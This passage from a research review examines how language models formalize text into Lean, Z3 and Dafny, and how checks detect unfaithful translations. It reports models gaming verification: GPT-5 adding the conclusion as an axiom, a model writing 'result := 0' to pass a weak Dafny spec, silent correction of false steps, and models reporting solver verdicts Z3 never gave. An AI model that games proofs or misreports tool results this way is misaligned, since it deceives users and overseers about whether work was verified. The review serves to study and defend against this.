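- **Nudged:** as in the directed condition, but with a hint that "a straightforward literal translation" might not be enough, and without the worked example of a failure report.

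In the *two-stage pipeline*, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A second call received this file and the original text, and had to supply the proof. The model was instructed not to change the axioms, but it returned the whole file and could change any line. A script compared the two versions afterwards.

The researchers looked for three warning signs: a compiled proof of a wrong answer, successful proofs of both True and False for the same problem, and changes to the locked file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the axioms in the flagged cases with the premises. It also examined a sample of correct answers, because an unfaithful translation can still lead to the right answer.

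### Unified generation: few forced proofs

In unified generation, 87% to 99% of the files compiled. The compilation rate is a poor measure of how often the models proved something, because a model that answers Uncertain can submit axioms with no theorem, and that file still compiles. The rate of definite answers (True or False) and their accuracy matter more. In the baseline condition, 94% to 98% of definite answers were right across both datasets.

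The FOLIO results can be set against the dataset's own labels. If a model always translated faithfully and found every proof, it would withhold a definite answer exactly as often as the labels imply:

| Setup (FOLIO) | No definite answer, implied by labels | No definite answer, GPT-5 | No definite answer, DeepSeek-R1 | Definite answers right, GPT-5 | Definite answers right, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
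| Baseline | 34.0% | 43.1% | 42.9% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| Directed, True | 64.5% | 65.7% | 64.4% | 88.9% | 87.9% |
| Directed, False | 69.5% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 89.9% | 91.8% |
| Nudged, True | 64.5% | 61.7% | 61.6% | 86.2% | 87.9% |
| Nudged, False | 69.5% | 67.9% | 67.7% | 86.0% | 91.2% |
| Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.9% | 36.7% | 70.5% | 78.2% |

In the baseline condition, both models withheld a definite answer more often than the labels require. When told to prove a particular answer, they reported failure only 1.6 to 2.9 points less often than they should have. A model could have forced any of these proofs by adding a single axiom, so this small gap is good evidence that neither model did so habitually.

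The wrong answers suggest the same. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 124 wrong answers from unified generation and judged the translation faithful in 95. A valid proof from faithful axioms can't yield a wrong answer, so those 95 cases must come from wrong labels, contradictory or ambiguous texts, a mismatch between the proof and the reported answer, or errors the judge missed.

The most common error among the 29 unfaithful translations was adding a common-sense fact that the premises did not contain (11 cases). Only two included the conclusion as an axiom. Unfaithful translations made up 17 of 49 wrong answers in the nudged condition and 12 of 75 in the other two conditions combined. The nudged condition included a hint that a literal translation may not suffice. This hint probably encouraged unfaithful translations, although a model that responds to it by adding common-sense facts is partly following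 instructions.

For each model and condition, between 7 and 11 FOLIO problems had proofs of both the conclusion and its negation. Most of these problems were faulty. In one story, one premise is that James works in the lab, and the next is that he does not. A faithful translation of that story proves everything, so the result is vacuous even though the model made no error. After Kim and colleagues removed eight faulty problems, at most four problems with proofs in both directions remained for any model and condition.

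Multi-LogiEval had a similar problem with ambiguous questions, such as "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" The premises imply that Alex didn't get sunburnt, so the claim is trivially true if read as an implication, but false if it also asserts that he did.

### The two-stage pipeline: fabricated axioms and early mistranslations

Separating translation from proof does not fully prevent gaming, even though the model must commit to its axioms before it tries to prove anything. GPT-5 added axioms to the locked file in 107 of 909 runs (about 12%), and DeepSeek-R1 did so once.

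Two of the 107 cases came from faulty problems. In 59 of the other 105, GPT-5 stated the conclusion as an axiom, like `h1` in the seating example. In 17 it added a common-sense fact, in 13 it added something with no basis in the text or in common sense, and in 12 its addition made the axioms contradictory. The judge classified two of the remaining four as mistranslations and two as faithful.

GPT-5 seems to have fabricated axioms as a fallback. It did so on 88 problems, and on 73 of these it did so in only some runs. On those 73 problems, runs with a fabricated axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without one.

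The setup probably contributed. The second prompt told the model to replace `sorry` with a valid proof, and its only worked example ended in success. The model could not correct a poor translation from the earlier stage. The theorem was also fixed before anyone knew whether it was true, so when the right answer was False, it had no faithful proof. In 26 cases, GPT-5 reversed the theorem instead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this design may cause unfaithfulness. The experiment therefore shows how GPT-5 behaved when told to deliver a proof from axioms it could not revise, but it doesn't establish that separating the stages causes gaming in general.

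The effect on answers was still large. On FOLIO problems labelled Uncertain, GPT-5 gave a definite answer 13 times in the baseline condition and 90 times in the two-stage pipeline, over the same number of runs. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure rose from 12 to 55, although it almost never edited the locked file. The script couldn't detect DeepSeek-R1's errors because they were already in the first-stage translation and so appeared in both versions of the file.

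First-stage translations also varied between runs. "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. The version about everyone is much stronger, so it makes more conclusions provable.

### Olympic medals and designs "by" Max

Case 177, from FOLIO, shows both failures on the same problem. One premise reads: "The United States won the most medals in Tokyo." The conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. Strictly, this needs a bridging rule: if an event took place somewhere, whoever won the most medals in that place won the most at that event. No premise states the rule. These are the two translations, without the proofs:

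```lean
-- GPT-5
axiom P3 : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics

-- DeepSeek-R1
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
```

GPT-5 treated the place and the event as separate, so it could not derive the theorem. In the second stage it added the theorem itself as an axiom, although the bridging rule would have been far easier to defend. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 still answered Uncertain and acknowledged that the extra axiom was illegitimate. A pipeline that took its answer from Lean's result would have reported True. An empty proof therefore does not necessarily make the answer wrong, and the figure of 107 fabrications counts altered files rather than false answers.

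DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the event, which made the premise identical to the theorem. Its reasoning trace contains the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but the model used the reading anyway. It answered True, which matches the label, and the judge found nothing wrong.

DeepSeek-R1 passes and GPT-5 fails when only their answers are scored, even though GPT-5's original translation was closer to the text. Many readers would defend DeepSeek-R1's interpretation, since "won the most medals in Tokyo" naturally refers to the games. But Lean contributed nothing to the answer, because DeepSeek-R1 made the only real inference while translating, and Lean then only confirmed that a statement implies itself.

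Case 41 is harder to defend. The conclusion concerns "a design by Max", meaning one that Max created. In the baseline condition, DeepSeek-R1 used a predicate called `Adores` and "interpreted" the phrase "as referring to designs adored by Max". The answer reached in the trace was Uncertain, but the model reported True, and the label is False. The judge also missed this changed predicate.

Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's classifications by hand and found six missed errors, along with false alarms about logically equivalent formulas. The counts could therefore be too high or too low, but subtle mistranslations are probably undercounted. The signals also work best when the answer is wrong, so they mostly missed unfaithful translations that led to right answers. The study covers two models from 2025 and pressured them only through the wording of the prompt. It supports the claim that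 these models rarely forced a proof when they could easily report failure, but it can't rule out gaming by newer models or by models trained on a reward for finished proofs.

### Specifications that ask too little

Software verification has the same weak point. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that relies on Z3. An `ensures` clause states what a method guarantees about its result, and a `requires` clause states what the method may assume about its input. Dafny proves that the code meets these clauses, even if they require very little of the code.

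In Cowbell Packing, a task from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, the only guarantee was `ensures result >= 0`. A model trained on the verifier's results wrote `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted it. The fault was in the formalization the model was given. A clause such as `requires false` is worse, because no input satisfies it and so every guarantee holds vacuously. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write specifications, gives zero reward for such clauses, since a vacuous specification that passes could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails.

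In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier pipeline in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler then turns it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification. For most programs, Dafny had checked properties such as whether the code terminates, but not whether it returns the right result.

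These figures are not evidence of gaming, because the pipeline's own prompt example had no `ensures` clause and the model followed it. Vempaty and colleagues also point out that an `ensures` clause can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition, so the share of useful guarantees may be higher than 1.9%, though it can't exceed the 5.3% of programs that had an `ensures` clause. They criticize reporting the 99.1% as if it measured correctness.

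A guarantee that refers to a definition can also be too weak. In the group's example, a method should return the largest number in a list, and its guarantee uses a predicate called `MaxCorrect`. The predicate accepts any number that isn't negative, so a method that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. In the group's own pipeline, every verified program refers to its specification, yet 11% to 15% of them failed hidden tests on two sets of Rust problems.

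When models write the specifications themselves, weak ones appear to be much more common than empty ones. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failed Dafny specifications from a trained model. Sixty were too weak, 51 could not be verified, and only four were trivial. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verifiable code in Lean, includes a case where the problem guarantees that all numbers in two lists are unique and that one list is a subset of the other. The model wrote the precondition as `True`. That error makes the proof harder, because the code must also work for inputs that the problem excludes. A model looking for an easy proof would have made the precondition too strong, so this looks like carelessness.

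### Misformalized mathematics

A prover that works on a published mathematical problem usually can't choose its axioms. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes the workarounds that developers have to block: a model may add hypotheses to the theorem, change a definition it depends on, or bring in unjustified axioms. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on open problems posed by Paul Erdős and uses a checker that rejects all three. The checker accepts a proof only if the theorem and every definition behind it are identical to a trusted copy and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A similar check against the locked file would have stopped GPT-5's fabrications but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations, because those were part of the locked file.

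The trusted copy can itself be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of mathematical problems in Lean, classifies 291 misformalized statements that its contributors have corrected. In 48% of them, the formalizer had misrepresented the text, for instance by omitting a hypothesis. In another 35%, the formalizer had overlooked how Lean treats some object. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

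```lean
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)                -- wrong
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)      -- corrected
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial therefore satisfies the wrong version, which requires every coefficient to be odd, so any theorem about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" would have been vacuously true. In another case, Alexeev and Mixon (2025, *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*) discovered that the Lean version of a conjecture about arithmetic modulo *v* accidentally allowed *v* to be zero.

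Experts make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote 50 statements by hand and reviewed each one. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them, which the group fixed before publication.

Sometimes the flaw is in the original problem statement. Erdős Problem 728, as worded on the website that collects these problems, lacked an upper bound and was trivial if taken literally. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the intended meaning was still unclear on January 4, 2026, when Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle produced a formal proof on January 6, and the problem then counted as solved. Lean would have accepted a valid proof of either the trivial version or the intended one.

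Most misformalizations do not make a problem easier. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 unfaithful ones, of which seven were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. At most two of the weaker ones had a trivial shortcut. Provers also don't always use a flaw that would help them. The Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof did not rely on it. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), Claude introduced assumptions from which it could have derived a contradiction, but it never did.

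When given a false statement, some provers have behaved much as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did in unified generation. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a system that recognized a faulty theorem about prime numbers and proved its negation. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory, the AI agent working on three false statements reviewed them several times but never questioned them. It kept reporting that the proofs were unfinished and proposed ever larger rewrites. A person eventually found counterexamples.

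A prover can succeed on several readings of an ambiguous problem and still leave the question unsettled. Part of Erdős Problem 741 concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set. Mathematicians define density in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The claim was still open for lower density.

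## Checking that the formal version matches the question

Suppose a formalizer encodes "Ann is left of Bob" backwards, as `bob < ann`. With the rule about Cy, the program has two solutions, Bob-Ann-Cy and Bob-Cy-Ann, and both break the puzzle's rule about Ann and Bob. The two-run test then proves that Bob must sit in chair 1, which the puzzle forbids. Z3 works correctly throughout and reports no error.

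### Why there is no general test

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) splits correctness into two conditions. A formalization is sound if everything it allows is intended, and complete if it allows everything intended. Leaving out the rule about Cy gives a complete but unsound version, which also allows Cy-Ann-Bob. Reading "left of" as "immediately left of" gives a sound but incomplete version, which excludes Ann-Cy-Bob. The reversed rule is neither sound nor complete.

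A program can't test these conditions directly, because only the person who asked the question knows what they intended. Programmers can run ordinary code on test inputs, but *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) says there is "no executable bridge" between a sentence and a formula.

A translation can be checked against a reference, which is a formal version that experts have already approved. New questions rarely come with one, since writing it is the task the formalizer has to do. Experts can also review each translation by hand, but *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) points out that this is too expensive at scale.

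Even with a reference, no program can settle every comparison. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is always true. Two formulas are equivalent when each implies the other, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair either. A prover that searches long enough will find a proof if the formulas are equivalent, but it may run forever if they aren't.

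This limit hardly matters for puzzles. Three people can sit in only six orders, so Z3 can always compare two versions of the seating rules. The bigger problem is usually that there is no reference version to compare against, and most checks are designed to work without one.

### Translating there and back

A round-trip check needs only the original text. A model formalizes the text, a separate call translates the formula back into English, and a third call formalizes that English. The solver then looks for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If it returns unsat, the two formulas are equivalent.

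The result for the reversed seating rule depends on which of the translations confuse left and right:

| Which steps reverse "left" | Back-translation of `bob < ann` | Second formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first formalization | Bob is left of Ann | `bob < ann` | Equivalent, error missed |
| Both formalizations | Bob is left of Ann | `ann < bob` | Different, error caught |
| All three translations | Ann is left of Bob | `bob < ann` | Equivalent, error missed |

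An accurate back-translation of a wrong formula preserves the mistake, so the solver does not detect an isolated error. Comparing the English sentences would reveal the error in the first two rows. In the third row, the back-translation matches the original word for word, so both comparisons pass despite the error. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that back-translation can hide errors in this way.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they differed, a model identified the first faulty translation and redid it along with any later ones, up to three times. After these repairs, the formulas were equivalent for 79% to 86%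 of the rules. GPT-5.2 nearly always identified the first translation as faulty, mainly because it was prompted to check that one first. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's errors, the rates reached 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules.

These rates measure agreement, which a repair can produce without improving the formalization. In more than half of its diagnoses, Claude attributed the fault to the last translation, and redoing that translation leaves the original formula unchanged.

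In a separate test, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each rule with its back-translation. After repair, rules that failed the solver's check were 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely as rules that passed to have a back-translation that contradicted the original or seemed unrelated to it. About 15% of the rules that passed had such a back-translation, both before and after repair, so by this rough measure the repaired rules were no worse than the rest.

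One member of the team also judged 25 formalizations without seeing the solver's verdict, and found that 13 of the 14 that had passed the round trip were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed it. The sample is small, but a failed round trip seems to be a reason to look at a rule again and only weak evidence that its formalization is wrong.

### Testing concrete cases

People often check an equation by trying a few numbers. Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, do the same with constraints. For each constraint, a model reads the English description and writes one example that obeys it and one that breaks it. It then translates both for the solver. Together with the constraint, the good example must come out sat and the bad one unsat. For the reversed rule, the test looks like this:

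```python
from z3 import *

ann, bob, cy = Ints("ann bob cy")
setup = [And(c >= 1, c <= 3) for c in (ann, bob, cy)]
setup.append(Distinct(ann, bob, cy))
rule = bob < ann                   # meant: Ann is left of Bob

def test(*example):
    s = Solver()
    s.add(*setup, rule, *example)
    return s.check()

print(test(ann == 1, bob == 2))    # good example: unsat, should be sat
print(test(ann == 2, bob == 1))    # bad example: sat, should be unsat
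```

Both examples expose the error, and the model can use the failed case to repair the rule. A subtler error, such as writing the rule as "immediately left of" (`ann == bob - 1`), passes both tests. Only an example with a gap between the two people, such as Ann in chair 1 and Bob in chair 3, would expose it. The examples also depend on how the model interprets the question. If it numbers the chairs from the right, it will swap the good and bad examples, and the reversed rule will pass.

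With GPT-4, the method verified 22% of answers to law school admission questions and 75% of answers on ProofWriter, a set of simpler deduction problems. The other three datasets fell in between. According to the datasets' own labels, 94% to 100% of the verified answers were right. After Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected labels they found to be wrong, the figure was 100% on all five datasets. For the law school questions, that figure is based on only about 50 answers, so the true error rate could still be a few percent. The figure also measures whether the answers were right, not whether the programs were faithful to the questions, and an unfaithful program can still pick the right option out of five.

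A failed test is more informative here than a failed round trip. The researchers examined a sample of failures by hand and found that the program was wrong in about three quarters of them, while the example alone was wrong in 10%.

The weaker GPT-3.5 verified no answers on two of the five datasets, and five of the answers it verified were wrong. Two of the five had too few examples. In one of these, the program merged "nice" and "kind" into a single predicate, which an example of someone nice but unkind would have revealed. Two other programs contained extra constraints. In the fifth case, GPT-3.5 turned "Fiona is quiet" into "Fiona is not quiet" in both the program and the example.

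*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) applies a similar idea to software. Its method runs each candidate assertion about a piece of code on automatically generated inputs and scores how well the assertion covers the original sentence.

### Comparing with a reference or a library

When a reference formalization exists, the direct method is to have Lean prove that it and the new statement imply each other. The proof attempt can fail even when the two are equivalent, because they express the same mathematics differently.

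Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) break the comparison into smaller parts in *SHADOWBENCH*. They write a set of simpler theorems, called shadows, that together are equivalent to the reference. A new statement passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. For the seating rules, the shadows could be "Ann is left of Bob" and "Cy is not in chair 1". The reversed version fails because it doesn't imply the first shadow. The "immediately left of" version implies both shadows, but it fails because they also allow a gap between Ann and Bob and so don't imply it.

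The benchmark has 178 problems at postgraduate to research level. A language model drafted the shadows, Lean checked whether they matched the reference, and mathematicians corrected those that didn't, which took about ten minutes per problem. The strongest system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and a Lean toolkit, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% of its outputs passed the shadow check.

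Experts agreed with the shadow check on 98.8% of outputs, with the direct comparison on 80.6%, and with a check that accepts anything that compiles on 17.8%. So experts rejected about 82% of the outputs even though they compiled, and a check that rejected everything would have agreed with them about as often as the direct comparison did. The shadow check did far better, but it inherits any mistake in the reference, and Han and colleagues withdrew one problem for that reason.

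Another way to test a formalized theorem is to check whether the proofs that depend on it still compile. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving*, took 2,206 theorems from five Lean projects, replaced each one with a model's version, and recompiled everything that relied on it. Suppose a model should state that a + b = b + a but writes a + b = a + b. Lean accepts this trivial theorem, but later proofs that need to swap the terms no longer compile. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's theorems, 80.3% compiled on their own and 38.9% passed this test. A theorem that passes may still be wrong, because the later proofs may not use every part of it.

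### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can compare the question with the formal version without a reference or a solver, but its errors are hard to predict. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) divides the job among four judges, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. One checks that every symbol has a basis in the source or a library, another compares each statement with its source sentence, a third looks for missing claims, and the fourth checks that the conclusion follows.

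The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with human labels. The judge that compares statements with sentences missed 9.8% of the unfaithful statements on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, but 73.3% on ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. It still agreed with the human labels on 90.5% of ProofNet statements because most of them were faithful, so a developer who looked only at agreement would probably overlook this weakness.

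Even so, this judge was useful. When Xu and colleagues removed it, a larger share of problems had a wrong output that passed all remaining checks. On ProofNet the share was 15.2% instead of 9.0%, and on e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences, it was 28.0% instead of 10.7%. The true shares are probably higher, since another LLM judge determined which outputs were wrong, and it missed 72.1% of unfaithful outputs on ProofNet. An invented premise is easy to overlook when it is plausible. In one e-SNLI problem, the formalizer added the premise that someone is human to complete a chain of reasoning, and the judge didn't flag it.

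A judge is most likely to miss a misreading that it shares with the formalizer. If both number the chairs from the right, the judge will accept `bob < ann`. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut's judge missed the misreading of designs "by" Max.

Expectations shared by the model and the judge may cause such errors too. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, inserted "not" into premises so that they contradicted common sense. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini with a theorem prover fell from 84% to 64%. Syntax errors did not increase, so the researchers concluded that the model often formalized the negation wrongly. A judge with the same expectations could easily miss the "not" as well. Feedback from the parser reduced syntax errors but did not consistently improve accuracy.

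### Matching phrases with code

A verdict alone gives a developer little help in repairing a statement. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores the premises and the conclusion separately and reports what has changed, such as a missing assumption or a reversed implication. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, go further by having a model link each phrase of the text to the Lean code that expresses it. The model labels each link faithful or unfaithful and marks phrases or code that have no counterpart. The whole statement counts as unfaithful if any link is unfaithful.

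For the seating rule, the link between "left of" and `<` would be unfaithful, but the links for the names would be fine. In real cases, whether a link is faithful often depends on text elsewhere in the source. For example, one linear algebra textbook states a theorem about a vector space V and explains much earlier that the scalars may be real or complex numbers. The Lean version in ProofNet, a dataset curated by experts, covered only complex numbers, and other experts later found the mistake.

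Feng and colleagues annotated 460 statements with 4,982 links, 750 of them unfaithful, and tested eight models. GPT-6 Astra judged whole statements with a balanced accuracy of 93.1% (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful statements). It was much worse at locating the errors, with an F1 score of 47.8%, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. It found every error in 34.3% of the unfaithful statements, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more errors. Most of the errors it missed were in passages it had not linked.

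Such a model can distinguish faithful statements from unfaithful ones fairly well, but a developer who fixes only the errors it reports will often still have an unfaithful statement. Its verdicts look far better than those of the GPT-5.4-mini judge on ProofNet. The stronger model and the supplied context probably both contributed to the difference, although the two studies used different data.

The group also removed the context from some statements, leaving 85 that could be faithful or unfaithful depending on how the reader fills the gap. GPT-6 Astra recognized only 28.2% of these as ambiguous. For 52 of the 85, it judged each reading correctly when that reading was stated, but gave a definite verdict every time when neither was. The seating puzzle has such a gap because it doesn't specify whether chair 1 is on the left. If the chairs are numbered from the right, `bob < ann` is the correct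 encoding.

### False steps must stay false

Some developers use autoformalization to check a model's reasoning step by step. A formalizer translates each step into Lean, and a prover tries to prove it. The translation has to keep a false step false so that the check can catch it. If the formalizer corrects the step while translating it, the prover proves a statement the model never wrote, and the mistake stays in the reasoning.

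The step "Ann is left of Bob, so Ann is not in chair 1" is false, since Ann can sit in chair 1 with Bob in chair 2. A formalizer might notice that "not in chair 3" would be true and write that instead. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. It is also a form of formalization gaming. The opposite failure, error induction, turns a true step into a false statement.

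The group extracted 12,784 steps from 1,179 mathematical solutions that people had marked as correct. GPT-5.2 then altered each step slightly to make it false, and a panel of three models judged that 97.8% of the changes had worked. Eight systems formalized both versions of each step, and a prover tried to prove or refute each formalization. If the prover proves the formal version of an altered step, the system has silently corrected the error. If it refutes the formal version of an original step, the system has introduced an error. Cases where the prover finds neither a proof nor a refutation don't count as failures, so the measured rates are lower bounds.

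The four models trained specifically for formalization often corrected false steps. Goedel, the best of them at translating true steps, had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder datasets. General-purpose models corrected false steps less often. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, and on every dataset they had fewer failures overall than any specialized model.

In one case, the researchers made a step false by changing the number 45 to 51. The step assumed that 3^x = 5. The specialized model Kimina treated x as a real number when it formalized the original step, but as a natural number when it formalized the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the formal version of the false step was vacuously true.

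Cornish and colleagues suggest that silent correction is a side effect of training models to write provable Lean statements. This would explain why the specialized models do it more often, but the study did not test the explanation by varying the training. A low failure rate also doesn't prove that a formalizer is faithful, because one that wrote 0 = 0 for every true step and 0 = 1 for every false one would get a perfect score.

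### With and without a library of definitions

Comparison with a reference works best in mathematics, where both versions can use the definitions in Mathlib. Preparing shadows makes sense for a benchmark, which reuses them for many outputs, but not for a question asked once. If other theorems in the library already depend on the result, recompiling them needs no new annotation. When none of these checks is available for a new theorem, the best filter is probably a strong judge given the relevant definitions and surrounding text.

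Equivalence checks are much harder to use when the model invents its predicates. One formalization may contain `LeftOf ann bob` and another `RightOf bob ann`. Both are faithful, but a solver treats the predicates as unrelated unless a rule connects them. Amrollahi and colleagues avoided this by giving every call the same prepared vocabulary of close to 200 predicates. When the vocabulary lacked a needed predicate, the two formalizations sometimes used different substitutes and the check failed.

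Concrete examples work better for puzzles and schedules, because the examples can name actual chairs or times. Each rule needs several examples, including borderline ones, ideally written by a person or a different model. Examples are less useful if a predicate isn't linked to anything concrete. In the Lean version of the seating problem, `LeftOf` has no connection to chair numbers, so an example of Ann sitting left of Bob would only repeat the premise.

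For such predicates, a simple program can at least compare names. Hoppe and colleagues' program warned the model when the formal question used a predicate that appeared in none of the premises. This check catches a question about `Hears` when the premises only mention `CanHear`, but not a premise that lists the arguments of `LeftOf` in the wrong order.

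## Reporting a verdict the solver did not give

A faithful program supports an answer only if the solver runs it and the model reports the result correctly. With `bob != 2` added to the faithful seating program, Z3 returns sat, so Bob need not sit in chair 2. A model might still write that Z3 returned unsat and that Bob must therefore sit there. The user sees the same claim whether the model never ran the program, the run failed, or the model misreported the output.

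### Contract claims with and without Z3

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts with Z3's on legal text. It used ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs passages from 607 non-disclosure agreements with claims about them. The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts, so the researchers relabelled 400 examples by a stricter standard that a solver can apply. A claim is an Entailment if the passage and the claim's negation are unsatisfiable together, a Contradiction if the passage and the claim are unsatisfiable together, and Neutral otherwise.

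The stricter standard changed 109 labels, 89 of them to Neutral. In one Neutral example, the recipient may use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The claim is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose that the agreement doesn't state. This seems to follow, but only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. One way to write the example for Z3 is:

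```python
from z3 import *

Purpose   = DeclareSort("Purpose")
allowed   = Function("allowed", Purpose, BoolSort())    # permitted use
disclosed = Function("disclosed", Purpose, BoolSort())  # reason for disclosure
stated    = Function("stated", Purpose, BoolSort())     # in the agreement
p = Const("p", Purpose)

passage = ForAll(p, Implies(allowed(p), disclosed(p)))
claim   = ForAll(p, Implies(allowed(p), stated(p)))
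missing = ForAll(p, Implies(disclosed(p), stated(p)))   # not in the passage

def check(*formulas):
    s = Solver()
    s.add(*formulas)
    return s.check()

print(check(passage, Not(claim)))            # sat: not an Entailment
print(check(passage, claim))                 # sat: not a Contradiction
print(check(passage, missing, Not(claim)))   # unsat: now it follows
```

The first two runs make the claim Neutral, and the last shows which assumption would make it an Entailment. A model that answers Entailment without that assumption and presents the answer as Z3's commits what Wang and colleagues call scope laundering.

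The group also rewrote some Neutral claims so that the passage clearly supports or excludes them, which brought the dataset to 610 examples. They then compared four methods. In the first two, models chose a label after reading either the annotation guideline or the longer prompt written for formalization. In the third, models translated each example into formulas and judged the formulas themselves, supposedly by running the solver. In the fourth, the researchers ran the formulas through Z3. Models had three attempts to repair a faulty program before the group marked it invalid.

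| Model | Guideline, label only | Formalization prompt, label only | Own judgment of formulas | Z3 | Invalid programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

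Always answering Neutral would score 48%. Small differences in the table mean little, because two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels. They mostly disagreed about whether a claim was Entailment or Neutral.

Wang and colleagues counted a case as scope laundering when the model judged that the formulas showed an Entailment or a Contradiction but Z3 returned Neutral. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate fell to 28.6% when invalid inputs were excluded. Wang and colleagues don't state the denominator. It can't be all examples, because excluding the 15.6% of Qwen's programs that were invalid could lower 52.5% only to about 44%. Such disagreements were common, but the figures don't establish how often a user would meet one.

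### Whether the models could run Z3

The study by Wang and colleagues gives little reason to think that the models had a solver and ignored it, although the word "laundering" suggests this. They write that they prompted the models to classify "by running the solver", but elsewhere they describe the same condition as reasoning directly over the formulas. They mention no sandbox, tool interface or execution log for this condition, and the real Z3 runs belong to a separate pipeline. Their appendix includes the annotation guideline but not the prompt that asked for a solver run.

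The models most likely could only write text. If so, none of them could have run Z3, and the prompt encouraged them to act as if they had. An honest model would have replied that it had no solver, or presented the label as its own judgment. Wang and colleagues quote no answer in which a model states that Z3 returned a particular verdict. Their rates therefore measure disagreement with Z3, and the number of explicit false claims is unknown.

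The result still matters to developers who use a model in place of a solver. A program that receives only the word "Entailment" can't check whether Z3 or the model produced it.

### When departing from Z3 raises accuracy

All five models scored higher when they judged the formulas than when Z3 did. In the 2023 *LINC* control experiment, by contrast, the small model StarCoder+ gained nothing from formulas without a prover.

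Part of the gap comes from invalid programs, which apparently count as wrong answers. Among the programs that ran, Z3's accuracy was roughly 59% for DeepSeek, 64% for GPT-OSS, 57% for Qwen and 59% for Llama. Compared with these figures, the models' own judgments were no more accurate for Llama and about one point more accurate for GPT-OSS, but still 12 points more accurate for Qwen. The comparison is rough because the models' own judgments cover all the examples, not just those whose programs ran.

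Z3 also gives too many Neutral verdicts when a formalization leaves out an assumption or uses two predicates for the same thing. With Llama's formulas, Z3 wrongly returned Neutral for Entailments in 27.3% of cases, compared with 6.7% for Llama's own judgment. But Llama made the opposite mistake more often than Z3, calling 18.8% of examples Entailments when they were Neutral, compared with 11.3% for Z3.

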